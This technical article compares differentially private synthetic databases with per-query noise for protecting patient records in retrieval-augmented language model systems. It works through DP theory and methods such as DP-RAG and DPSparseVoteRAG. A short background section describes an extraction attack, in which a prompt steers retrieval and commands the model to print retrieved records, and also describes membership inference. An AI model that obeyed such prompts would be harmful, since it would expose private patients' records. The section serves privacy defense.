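# Differentially private synthetic databases compared with per-query noise in language model systems that answer many queries

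## Background: private documents, language models and differential privacy

Differentially private synthetic databases and per-query noise are two ways to limit what a language model reveals about the private documents it uses to answer questions. Both rely on differential privacy (DP), a mathematical bound on how much any one record can influence a system's output. A system that uses per-query noise applies the bound every time someone asks a question, while one that uses a synthetic database applies it once, before the first question.

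DP predates today's language models. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it a relatively mature technology, and large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use it to analyze data. Its use on free text is much more recent.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, which end at some date and normally exclude private files such as a hospital's patient records. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the model with relevant documents along with each question. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. For example, a medical assistant could use RAG to draw on a hospital's patient records when answering thousands of questions from patients and staff.

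The hospital indexes its records in advance. It cuts them into short passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. At University Hospital Essen, for example, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, worked with 400,000 clinical documents from 163,840 patients. They cut these into about 3.2 million passages of at most 450 characters and tested retrieval both within one patient's file and across patients.

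Now a patient writes that she often wheezes and gets short of breath, and asks what illness she might have. The same embedding model turns her question into a vector. The system then performs top-k retrieval, which selects the k stored passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector, where k is a small number the designer sets.

The system then puts the question and the k passages into one prompt, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a score, or logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to exp(score/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly high scores dominate. The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

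Hospitals have a reason to want language models to use real records. In the experiments of *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, retrieval from real doctor–patient dialogues made a model's medical answers more accurate and better grounded in fact than they were without retrieval.

### How private records leak out

The simplest kind of leak can happen without an attacker. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the wheezing question. The closest passage is the record of John Smith, aged 32, who had the same symptoms and was diagnosed with asthma. The model answers that, like John Smith, 32, the patient may have asthma. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives a similar example, in which someone asks about the common side effects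 of radiation therapy and the answer includes identifiable details of another patient. In both cases the system worked as designed, because it retrieved the most relevant text and the model used it.

In an extraction attack, someone deliberately tries to obtain the records using a prompt with two parts, which *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes as an information component and a command component. The information component steers retrieval towards the documents the attacker wants, and the command component tells the model to print whatever it has received.

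A membership inference attack has a narrower aim. The attacker already holds a candidate document and wants to know whether it is in the database. If the database belongs to a cancer clinic, membership reveals the patient's diagnosis. Early versions of the attack blank out words in the candidate and ask the system to fill them in. If the document is in the database, retrieval is likely to bring it into the prompt, and the model fills the gaps unusually well. Some gaps are easy to fill without the document, so later attacks compare the result with that of a reference RAG system. *E-MIA* (2026) instead identifies the real vulnerability as the system's access to specific, checkable details that occur only in that document, such as an exact date or an unusual dose in a patient record.

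Bodea and colleagues found that anonymisation is among the most commonly proposed remedies. Deleting the name "John Smith" would have improved the answer above, but his age, symptoms and date of diagnosis may still identify him to someone who knows him. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, note that attackers have repeatedly re-identified people by linking "anonymous" data with outside sources. They also warn against assuming that data are private just because they are synthetic. A generative model can memorise its source data and reproduce records nearly word for word. Having a model rewrite every patient file therefore does not by itself guarantee privacy.

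### The definition of differential privacy

DP starts from a comparison between two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains a record that the other lacks. Such databases are neighbours. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality has to hold with D and D′ in either order. M can be anything that reads the records and releases something, whether a single answer, a long series of answers or a database of generated text. Some papers define neighbours by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one, which makes the guarantee roughly twice as strong for the same ε, according to Ponomareva and colleagues. A later section on running systems discusses what should count as "one record" when a patient has several files.

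DP still allows an assistant to use general knowledge. If hundreds of records connect wheezing with asthma, the assistant can say so, because the connection would remain if any one record were removed. The assistant cannot rely on information found only in John Smith's record.

When δ is zero, e^ε caps the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an output is when a given record is present than when it is absent. The cap is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that John Smith's record is in the database. At ε = 1, no output can raise that above about 0.27 per cent. At ε = 10, an output could in principle raise it to about 96 per cent.

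The parameter δ is an allowance for failure. If some output is impossible without John Smith's record, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes δ, so that output has probability at most δ when the record is included. Ponomareva and colleagues advise setting δ below 1/n, where n is the number of records, and give 1/n^1.1 as an example. For 400,000 records, that is about 7 in 10 million.

They also report that ε is usually considered reasonable below 10 and strong below 1. The first threshold looks generous, since ε = 10 allows a ratio of about 22,000. This is partly because DP is a worst-case guarantee. It holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power who already knows every other record, and it caps the ratio even for the most revealing output, however rare.

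A single (ε, δ) pair can also be a poor summary of a procedure. In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, Kulynych considers the best possible membership test against a procedure with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The pair alone is consistent with a test that wrongly reports "present" only 12 per cent of the time and wrongly reports "absent" equally rarely. If the procedure adds normally distributed noise, a full analysis puts both error rates at around 40 per cent, not far from guessing. An ε of 10 therefore rules out very little by itself, but it does not mean that an attack succeeds.

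### Two ways of adding randomness

Most of the methods in the following sections use one or both of two standard building blocks.

The Gaussian mechanism releases a number, or a list of numbers, after adding noise from a normal distribution. The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most that one record can change the true value. Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many records mention a certain drug, and the true count is 120. Adding or removing a record changes the count by at most 1, so Δ = 1. With noise of standard deviation σ = 5, the published figure might be 117 or 126, and it is within 10 of the true count about 95 per cent of the time. An observer who sees 117 has little basis for telling whether the true count was 119 or 120. The same noise would make a count of 3 useless, because it could easily come out as 8 or −2.

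For ε below 1, a standard rule sets σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, so halving ε doubles the noise. Computers cannot represent real numbers exactly, and in careless implementations the last digits of the noisy result have revealed the exact value. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, solve this problem for counts by drawing whole-number noise from a discrete version of the normal distribution, which gives essentially the same privacy and accuracy as continuous Gaussian noise.

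Noise of this kind is no help when the output is a choice from a list, such as a word. The exponential mechanism covers that case. It gives each option y a utility u(D, y), a score for how well the option fits the data, and picks y with probability proportional to

exp(ε · u(D, y) / (2Δ)),

where Δ is now the most that one record can change any option's utility. Suppose the hospital wants to name the most common diagnosis among patients who wheeze, and 8 records say asthma, 5 bronchitis and 2 pneumonia. Each record adds 1 to a single count, so Δ = 1. The table gives the chance of each choice at ε = 1, first with all the records and then after the removal of one asthma record.

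| Diagnosis | Records | Chance of selection | Chance with one asthma record removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 8 | 78.6% | 69.0% |
| Bronchitis | 5 | 17.5% | 25.4% |
| Pneumonia | 2 | 3.9% | 5.7% |

No probability changes by a factor of more than about 1.45, well below the permitted 2.7. With ε at 0.1, the choice would be nearly uniform, with probabilities of 38, 33 and 28 per cent. With ε at 10, asthma would be chosen almost every time.

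The formula has the same form as softmax, which also makes probabilities proportional to the exponential of a score. Mori and colleagues use this similarity. If each record's influence on the token scores has a fixed limit, a language model's usual random draw of each token is already an exponential mechanism, so the system needs no added noise.

### Zero-concentrated differential privacy

Generating even a short text takes hundreds of such draws, and adding up many small privacy losses is awkward with (ε, δ). Many of the methods compared here therefore track privacy loss using zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which has a single parameter ρ.

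For any particular output, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under D and its probability under D′. This is the privacy loss. With δ = 0, ordinary DP caps the loss at ε for every output. zCDP lets it occasionally run higher, provided that large losses are sufficiently rare. Formally, M satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbours and every α greater than 1,

D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρα, where D_α(P ‖ Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ_y P(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α).

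D_α is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger α gives more weight to outputs where the ratio of the two probabilities is extreme. Roughly, the condition makes the privacy loss behave no worse than a normal variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ.

The Gaussian mechanism has ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), which is 0.02 for the drug count above. For the exponential mechanism, the older analysis gave ρ = ε²/2, but Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, set out a proof that ε²/8 is enough. The choice of diagnosis at ε = 1 therefore has ρ = 0.125. When a procedure uses the same data repeatedly, its total ρ is the sum of the ρ values for each use.

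To report the result in the more familiar form, one picks a δ and converts:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

With δ = 10⁻⁶, the drug count's ρ of 0.02 becomes ε ≈ 1.07. This formula is conservative, and Canonne and colleagues prove a tighter conversion that gives about 0.90 for the same count. The relation between ε and ρ is far from proportional. At δ = 10⁻⁶, a total of ε = 1 corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.017 and a total of ε = 10 to ρ ≈ 1.35, so ten times the ε allows about 77 times as many operations of the same size.

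### The two designs

*From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) groups private RAG systems by when they use their privacy budget, and the comparison here uses the same grouping.

With query-time noise, the hospital keeps using its source database. For each question, the assistant retrieves real patient records and randomises the answer while generating it, so that no single record has much effect on the wording. Every answer causes some privacy loss, which accumulates over the thousands of questions. Some systems of this type manage the total with a per-document budget. They track the privacy loss for each record and stop using the record once its budget runs out.

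With a one-time release, the hospital uses its whole privacy budget before the assistant answers any queries. It generates a synthetic database from the patient records under DP, and the assistant retrieves from the synthetic texts just as it would from the real ones. The answers are post-processing, meaning computation on an output that is already private, and the assistant never reads the patient records.

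## Why one release can serve unlimited queries

The composition theorem determines how much privacy is used up as questions arrive when an assistant goes back to the patient records for every answer, and the post-processing theorem does so when it works only from a synthetic database.

### Basic composition

Suppose the hospital answers T questions from the same records, and the procedure that produces answer t satisfies DP with budget ε_t. By basic composition, the T procedures together satisfy DP with budget ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T. This holds even if people choose each question after reading the earlier answers, as an attacker would.

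For δ = 0 the proof takes a few lines. Under database D, the probability of a particular series of answers a₁, …, a_T is the product

Pr[a₁ | D] · Pr[a₂ | D, a₁] · … · Pr[a_T | D, a₁, …, a_(T−1)].

Given the same earlier answers, the person asks the same next question whether the source is D or its neighbour D′. Swapping D for D′ therefore multiplies factor t by at most e^(ε_t), and the whole product by at most e^(ε₁ + … + ε_T). Summing over all the series in a set S gives the inequality in the definition of DP. When the separate procedures have δ above zero, the δs add up too.

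Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers, each with ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁴. The basic bound for the series is ε = 10,000 and δ = 0.1. This ε allows a likelihood ratio of e^10,000, a number with more than 4,300 digits, so the bound gives John Smith no meaningful protection. The protection is gone long before the thousandth answer, because a single answer could make the attacker from the earlier example 96 per cent sure that Smith's record is present, and a second could raise that to 99.9998 per cent.

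The actual leak may be much smaller, but the hospital wanted a guarantee, and after the first few answers the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

### Post-processing

Let M be a procedure that satisfies (ε, δ)-DP and let g be any computation on its output. Then g(M(D)) also satisfies (ε, δ)-DP.

Let S be any set of possible final results. If g is deterministic, the final result is in S exactly when M's output is in R, the set of outputs that g maps into S. Since M is private, Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ, which is the required inequality for g(M(D)). If g is random, as when a language model samples tokens, the same argument works for each fixed outcome of its random draws. Averaging over those draws preserves the inequality because they do not depend on the patient records.

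M generates the synthetic database, and g is everything after that, from embedding the synthetic passages to writing the last answer. The proof does not limit how long g runs or how many questions it covers, so a release at ε = 10 stays at ε = 10 however many questions the system answers. With per-query noise at ε = 10 per answer, the basic composition bound after 1,000 answers is ε = 10,000.

### Why tighter accounting hardly helps

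Basic composition assumes that every answer does its worst and that all the losses point the same way. This is often too pessimistic. Some answers happen to make John Smith's presence look more likely and others make it look less likely, and these partly cancel. Advanced composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan introduced in 2010, takes advantage of this. In exchange for a small extra failure probability δ′, it bounds the total for T answers at ε each by

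ε · √(2T · ln(1/δ′)) + T · ε · (e^ε − 1).

When ε is small, the bound is much lower than under basic composition. With 1,000 answers at ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, it is about 1.8 instead of 10. The formula gives no improvement over basic composition once ε reaches ln 2, or about 0.69, because, as Zhang points out, the second term alone is then at least Tε, which is the basic bound.

Replacing the formula with a tighter bound saves little once ε per answer reaches 2. The optimal composition theorem gives the smallest bound that holds for every possible series of ε-DP procedures. Zhang calculates it for 100 answers and a total δ of 10⁻⁶. At ε = 1 per answer, the optimum is about 83.5 instead of 100. At ε = 2 it is 199.6 instead of 200, and from ε = 3 upwards the saving is below 0.001.

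The reason is easiest to see with a procedure that reports a patient's yes-or-no diagnosis but deliberately gives the wrong answer some of the time. With budget ε, it can report the correct diagnosis with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). That is 73 per cent at ε = 1, so about 27 of every 100 reports are false and cancel some of the true ones. At ε = 10, only about one report in 22,000 is false, so almost nothing cancels and the privacy losses add up.

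Particular mechanisms can do better than this worst case. Suppose each answer had a privacy loss like that of Gaussian noise. An answer with ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁶ would have ρ ≈ 1.35 in zCDP, and 1,000 of them would add up to about 1,353, which converts back to ε ≈ 1,630. This is a sixth of the basic bound but still gives no protection. Keeping the total for 1,000 answers to ε = 10 would leave each one with about ε = 0.27. The per-answer RAG systems that Zhang surveys need an ε of at least about 2 to outperform a model without retrieval.

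The hospital also can't claim a lower privacy loss per question because each question touches only a handful of its 400,000 documents. DP allows that reduction when a system works from a random sample of the records, because any given patient is probably not in the sample. Top-k retrieval doesn't sample randomly, so if John Smith's record is the best match for a question, the system will pick it every time. Zhang notes that drawing a random sample before retrieval would reduce the loss per question, but the sample would probably miss the few documents that the question needs, and the total loss would still grow in proportion to the number of answers.

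### The condition: no second look at the source

The post-processing argument requires that g never read the source database. A hospital could break this condition without noticing. For example, its assistant might normally use synthetic passages but search the real records when the synthetic ones look unhelpful. Each answer from such a search is a new use of the source database and needs its own noise and its own share of the privacy budget. The same applies if the system ranks synthetic passages by how closely they resemble real ones. It also applies if a developer tries several retrieval settings on the real records and keeps the best, because the patients' records then affect the answers, though only through the choice of setting.

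The language model has to meet the condition too. If the hospital fine-tuned it on patient files without DP, every answer carries information about those files, no matter which database the model retrieves from.

The privacy loss from a single synthetic release stays the same however many questions it is used to answer. Generating a new release from updated records requires using the source data again, so its privacy budget adds to the earlier one.

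### What no release can do

One release can serve unlimited queries at a fixed privacy loss, but it cannot answer all of them accurately. The theory covers counting queries, which return the fraction of records that have some property, such as "smoker with asthma". Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, showed that accurate answers to enough of these queries reveal the records themselves.

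*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with an attacker who knows everything about n patients except one secret bit each, such as whether the patient has a certain disease. The attacker asks for the number of positive patients in every possible group, which takes 2^n queries, and receives answers that are each off by at most αn patients. He then looks for a list of n bits that fits all the answers to within αn. The true list fits, so he will find at least one.

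Any list the attacker finds is wrong about at most 4αn patients. Suppose it were wrong about more. Then more than 2αn of the errors would be of the same type, say positive patients listed as negative. One of the 2^n queries covers exactly this group. For that query, the true count and the list's count would differ by more than 2αn, which is impossible because both must lie within αn of the same reported answer. If reported answers are off by at most 5 per cent of n, the attacker therefore recovers at least 80 per cent of the secrets.

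Even for a hospital with 100 patients, asking 2^n queries is infeasible. Dinur and Nissim's other attack needs only about n randomly chosen queries and an ordinary linear programming solver, but it needs more accurate answers. If every count is within E patients of the truth, the attacker gets at most on the order of E² secrets wrong, so the attack is serious when E is well below √n. For a million patients, √n is 1,000. If the published counts were accurate to within 100 patients, the attacker would be wrong about 10,000 people, or 1 per cent, up to a constant factor.

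Both attacks use nothing except the answers, so they work just as well on a synthetic database, from which anyone can calculate as many counts as they like. A synthetic database that satisfies DP with a small ε must therefore give wrong answers to many counting queries. Blum, Ligett and Roth (2013), in *A Learning Theory Approach to Noninteractive Database Privacy*, put a number on this. If the queries are varied enough to single out every subset of some 2n possible records, then any ε-DP release has to allow an error of at least 1/(2(e^ε + 1)) on one of them. At ε = 1 that is 13 percentage points. (At ε = 10 it is only 0.002 of a percentage point.)

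However, large errors do not make a release private. Cohen and colleagues give the example of publishing a random half of the records. This would answer a huge number of counting queries to within 5 per cent and prevent anyone from reconstructing 75 per cent of the secrets, but it would completely expose half the patients.

### A synthetic database for chosen questions

The attacks do not rule out a release that answers a very large number of queries moderately well, provided the queries are chosen in advance. In a result first published in 2008, Blum and colleagues showed that such a release exists and can take the form of a synthetic database. Let k now be the number of chosen counting queries rather than the number of retrieved passages, X the set of all possible records, and |X| its size. Blum and colleagues build the database in three steps.

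1. They show that a small database is enough. Draw m = ln k/α² records at random from the source database. For any one query, the chance that the sample is off by more than α is at most 2e^(−2mα²). Even multiplied by k, this is below 1, so some database of m records answers all k queries to within α. Its size does not depend on n.

2. They list every possible database of m records. There are |X|^m of them, and the list is the same whoever the patients are.

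3. They pick one with the exponential mechanism. The utility of a candidate is minus its worst error over the k queries. Changing one patient's record moves any fraction by at most 1/n, so the sensitivity is 1/n.

The last step works if the good candidates outweigh the bad ones. A candidate with worst error α/2 has weight e^(−εnα/4), while one with worst error α or more has weight at most e^(−εnα/2). There may be as many as |X|^m bad candidates, so the total weight of the bad ones stays small as long as εnα/4 is comfortably larger than m · ln|X|. Putting in m = ln k/α², dropping constants and solving for α gives

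α ≈ (ln|X| · ln k/(εn))^(1/3).

The number of queries, k, appears only inside a logarithm. The mechanism uses its privacy budget on a single choice, so extra queries matter only because they make a good candidate slightly harder to find. The accuracy guarantee covers only those k queries, though anyone may ask others without further privacy loss.

### Comparing the errors

The alternative is to answer the same k queries from the source database and add Gaussian noise to each answer. One record changes each fraction by at most 1/n, so the list of k answers has sensitivity √k/n, measured by straight-line distance. The noise on each answer is about √k/(εn), again ignoring constants and the factor that depends on δ.

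For example, a database might hold records for a million patients. Each record has 20 yes-or-no entries, so there are |X| = 2²⁰ possible records. The privacy budget for the whole set of queries is ε = 1.

| Number of counting queries | Typical error with per-query noise | Worst error with a synthetic database |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| 10¹² | 1 | 0.073 |

With a million queries, per-query noise is far better because it puts each count off by about 1,000 patients, while the synthetic database may be off by 58,000. With a trillion queries, the noise is as large as the whole range from 0 to 1, which makes the answers worthless, but the synthetic database's error has hardly changed. Restoring the constants would raise the synthetic figures by a factor of about 2.5 and the noise by about 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶, which wouldn't change the ranking.

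The two errors are equal at about 4.6 billion queries. No hospital assistant will receive that many, which weakens the theory as an argument for synthetic databases. If people only asked for counts, the hospital should add noise to each answer.

The comparison slightly favors per-query noise, because Blum and colleagues' method satisfies DP with δ = 0 and Gaussian noise does not. Under that stricter standard, the usual per-query method is Laplace noise, which grows with k instead of √k. The two errors would then be equal at about 53,000 queries, which a busy service might well reach.

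### Paying only when the model is wrong

A system can answer questions from the source database without using privacy budget on every one. Private multiplicative weights, an interactive method described by Hardt and Rothblum (2010) in *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis*, uses budget mainly when its own estimate of an answer is too inaccurate.

The method keeps a public model of the database that assigns a weight to every possible record. At the start all the weights are equal, as if every combination of symptoms and diagnoses were equally common. When a counting query arrives, the method compares the model's answer with a noisy answer calculated from the real records. If the two are close, it returns the model's answer and leaves the model unchanged. If they are far apart, it corrects the model. For example, if the model's estimate of the share of smokers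 with asthma is too low, the method multiplies the weight of every record for a smoker with asthma by a factor slightly above 1, lowers the other weights, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

The number of corrections is limited. Hardt and Rothblum measure the distance between the model and the real database by relative entropy, which starts at no more than ln|X| and cannot fall below zero. Each correction of an error of size α reduces it by roughly α². With |X| = 2²⁰ and α = 0.05, this allows about 5,500 corrections, again ignoring constants, whether the system answers a million queries or a trillion.

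The privacy analysis is harder because the method consults the real records in every round. In a round without a correction, an observer learns only that the model was close enough. For most queries, the outcome would have been the same without John Smith's record, so the round reveals almost nothing about him. His record can change the outcome only when the result is close to the threshold. These borderline rounds have a fair chance of ending in a correction, and since corrections are few, borderline rounds must be few too. Hardt and Rothblum call this "pay as you go" privacy.

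The resulting error grows roughly as log k/√n. For the million patients above, the formula gives about 0.027 for 10⁶ queries and 0.053 for 10¹², ignoring the factor for δ. That factor is about 14 at δ = 10⁻⁶, so at this database size the proven bound is worse than Blum and colleagues' bound, though it improves faster as n grows. The method also handles queries that nobody specified in advance, and its total privacy loss depends on how often the model is wrong, which is closer to what a hospital would want than a fixed loss per question. Some per-answer RAG systems apply a similar test to individual words, using privacy budget only when the private documents would change what the language model writes.

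### The price in computing time

These methods can require too much computation to be practical. In the example with a million queries, Blum and colleagues' method has around 2^83,000 candidate databases of about 4,200 records each, far more than any computer could list. Private multiplicative weights needs about one step per possible record for each query. That is feasible when each record has 20 yes-or-no entries, which give about a million possible records, but not when it has 100.

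Ullman and Vadhan (2020), in *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data*, proved that better programming cannot remove this obstacle in general, assuming one-way functions exist. Their result concerns two-way marginals, which are among the simplest statistics a synthetic database could preserve. A two-way marginal is the fraction of records with a given pair of values in a given pair of columns, such as "smoker: yes" and "asthma: yes". Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time DP algorithm can turn every source database into a synthetic one that keeps all two-way marginals to within a certain constant error.

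Digital signatures depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Ullman and Vadhan's proof uses a database in which every record contains a message with a valid signature, encoded so that simple statistics reveal whether the signature is valid. A synthetic database that preserves those statistics must also contain valid signatures. The algorithm generating it can either copy a signed message from a real record, which violates privacy, or forge a new one.

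The difficulty comes from requiring the output to be a database. With d columns there are only about (2d)² two-way marginals, and a hospital could quickly publish all of them with a little noise on each. But it takes too long to find a set of complete, realistic records that agrees with all the published numbers at once.

The theorem does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. Under that hypothesis, solving the logic problem 3-SAT with n variables takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2^(n · log log n/√(log n)). This is less than exponential but still grows faster than any polynomial, and a one-way function only has to withstand polynomial-time attackers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates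 that in practice the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

Ullman and Vadhan's worst-case result relies on databases of digital signatures, which are unlike patient records. Hardt and Rothblum consider the databases in such proofs arguably unnatural. They also show that their own method can run much faster when the records are spread fairly evenly over the possible values, with no single value too common. The faster method is private for every database, but its accuracy depends on that assumption. Practical generators of synthetic text also guarantee privacy for any database while their accuracy depends on the data, but they have no theorem establishing when the output will be accurate.

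### From counting queries to free text

Composition and post-processing apply to text unchanged because neither proof depends on the form of the outputs, but the accuracy theorems do not carry over as directly.

The main obstacle is that answering a patient's question, unlike counting records, doesn't average over the whole database. In a million records, one patient changes a fraction by at most a millionth, so even strong noise does little damage. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) studies the private release of similarity scores, which a RAG system uses to rank its documents. Each score runs from −1 to 1 and belongs to a single document, so replacing that document can change it by as much as 2. Under the paper's formula, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ require noise with a standard deviation of about 10.8, regardless of the number of documents.

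Writing the answer has the same problem. Suppose the hospital wants to give 1,000 answers of 200 words each within a total of ε = 10. Each word's share of the zCDP budget corresponds to an exponential mechanism with ε of about 0.007. If all eight retrieved records vote for "asthma" as the next word, the mechanism will make "asthma" only 3 per cent more likely than any given word with no votes. The text will therefore be gibberish, even though the same budget gives excellent counts. For this reason, a one-time release can be attractive after a fairly small number of questions, far fewer than the 4.6 billion queries at the crossing point.

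The accuracy guarantee for synthetic databases is no more useful for language model systems. With an error of 0.058 on a million records, the synthetic database can omit a drug reaction that 50,000 patients have had. A statistician who wants percentages may tolerate that error, but a patient who asks about the reaction needs at least one passage that mentions it.

There is also no agreed list of questions, because nobody can write down in advance everything that patients and staff will ask. Blum and colleagues' mechanism gets its accuracy from scoring every candidate database on k specified queries. Ponomareva and colleagues treat releasing data for a stated set of queries as a task for tables, and use proxy metrics of quality for synthetic text. A question such as "what illness might I have?" has no numerical answer from which to measure an error α. The language model adds a further complication,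 because it may answer correctly from its general knowledge when the synthetic passages are poor, or misread them when they are good.

The formulas also assume a manageable number of possible records, but a 100-token passage from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible versions. Blum and colleagues' error formula uses only the logarithm of this number, so the error for a million queries would rise from 0.058 to no more than about 0.25. But finding a suitable database, already infeasible, would become even harder.

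The negative results carry over more readily, though only for some questions. "How many of your patients over 60 with diabetes also have depression?" is a counting query in plain English, so Dinur and Nissim's attack applies if the assistant will answer it. An assistant that answered enough such questions accurately would reveal its patients' records, whether it used a synthetic database or the real one.

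## Methods that spend privacy when a question is asked

A privacy budget of ε = 10 is far too small for 1,000 answers if every word uses some of it, but it can be enough for a single answer if the system chooses carefully what to randomise. DP-RAG randomises every token. DPSparseVoteRAG uses its budget only for tokens that the model would not have written without the private documents. DP-KSA uses its budget to select keywords, and the model then writes the answer from them without using any more. These methods guarantee privacy for only one answer at a time. MURAG gives each document its own budget, so a question uses up privacy only for the documents it draws on.

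All four assume that the source database played no part in training the language model.

### DP-RAG: a random draw for every token

DP-RAG, which Nicolas Grislain published in 2025, randomises first the retrieval and then the writing. Zhang gives the outline.

Retrieval needs protection because, in top-k selection, whether one record is chosen depends on the others. If John Smith's record is among the k best matches, removing it lets in the next best record, so the retrieved set changes by two records instead of one. A relevance threshold avoids this because each record is selected on its own score. But the right threshold differs from question to question, and setting it at the score of the k-th best record would reveal something about that record. DP-RAG therefore picks the threshold with the exponential mechanism, favouring values that about k records exceed. Adding or removing one record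 changes the number above any threshold by at most 1, so a small ε is enough for a reasonable choice.

The model then scores every possible next token separately for each selected record. DP-RAG clips the scores, moving any score outside a fixed range to the nearest end of it, which limits how much one record can raise or lower a token's total score. It adds up the clipped scores, combines them with the probabilities the model gives when it sees no records, and uses the exponential mechanism again to draw each token from the result.

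An answer of L tokens uses a privacy budget of at most ε_ret + ε₁ + … + ε_L, where ε_ret is the amount used by the threshold, so longer answers use more. Suppose a 50-token answer has ε = 4.5 for its text at δ = 10⁻³. With zCDP accounting, each draw can use an ε of about 0.3. If every selected record gives a token the highest possible score, the token's weight rises, relative to a token that scores zero, by a factor of about 3 with 8 records and about 1,800 with 50. A factor of 3 will seldom add a fact that the model could not have produced without the records, so the method needs dozens of records that agree.

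Zhang's survey lists an ε of about 5 per answer, with δ = 10⁻³, as the setting Grislain reports for DP-RAG. The survey gives the lowest ε at which DPSparseVoteRAG and DP-KSA each beat a model without retrieval, but it gives no such value for DP-RAG.

### DPSparseVoteRAG: paying only for private words

Many words in an answer do not depend on the private documents. *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question of what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is. The paper's simpler algorithm, DPVoteRAG, runs the model on many groups of documents and takes a noisy vote on each token. It uses up its privacy budget on "The Great Gatsby is a", which the model could have written from the question alone, and never reaches "novel".

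DPSparseVoteRAG adds a test to avoid this:

1. It retrieves the most relevant documents and divides them at random into m groups. The experiments used 30 to 50 groups of one document each.
2. For each token, the model proposes one continuation per group and one with no documents.
3. The system counts how many groups agree with the unaided model. It adds Laplace noise to the count and compares it with a noisy threshold of around m/2.
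4. If the count is above the threshold, the system writes the unaided model's token at no charge.
5. If the count is below it, the system takes a noisy vote among the groups, deducts the cost from the budget and draws fresh noise for the threshold.
6. The answer ends when the model produces an end marker or the budget runs out.

The test in step 3 is the sparse vector technique. It saves privacy budget the same way private multiplicative weights does, but uses the unaided language model in place of the public model of the database.

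If noise were added to the vote count of every token in a large vocabulary, a token with no votes could easily win by chance. OPT, one of the models Koga and colleagues tested, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens. They therefore use a mechanism called LimitedDomain, which considers only the tokens with the most votes. It sometimes returns no token, and the answer then stops.

The privacy loss from an answer depends on how many noisy votes it needs, regardless of its length. With a total budget of ε = 10 and ε = 2 per vote, the system can take five votes. Koga and colleagues fix this budget before the model starts writing, so they count the same privacy loss for an answer that needs one private word as for an answer that needs five. They considered counting only the votes taken, but found that the available analysis works well for many small losses, whereas their method has a few large ones.

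They tested both algorithms on 100 questions from each of two standard sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with Wikipedia as a stand-in for the private database. On TriviaQA with the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and ε = 10, DPVoteRAG's output contained a correct answer for 49 per cent of questions, compared with 57 per cent for DPSparseVoteRAG. Across the three models in their main tests, DPSparseVoteRAG beat the model without retrieval mostly when ε was 10 or more.

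That threshold applies to well-documented facts. Koga and colleagues left out every question with fewer than 20 relevant documents because they expected DP methods to fail on those. Testing on Wikipedia probably made the method look worse than it is. Language models have usually seen Wikipedia in training, so retrieval adds less than it would with real patient records. The method is also slow. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) reports about 259 seconds per answer, compared with 8 for ordinary RAG.

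### DP-KSA: private keywords, free text

DP-KSA does not spend privacy budget on individual tokens. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Flemings and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a few words can answer most benchmark questions. For example, "Imperial" and "Family" are enough to answer who lives in the Imperial Palace in Tokyo.

The system retrieves 80 documents and has the model write a complete answer from each one. It then counts how many of the 80 answers contain each word. Suppose that, for the patient who wheezes, the 20 most common words each appear in at least 45 answers and the next most common word appears in 15. Replacing one record changes one answer, which changes each word's count by at most 1 and the gap between two counts by at most 2. Because the gap here is at least 30, the same 20 words would remain the most common whatever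 John Smith's record contained, so the system can release them without noise.

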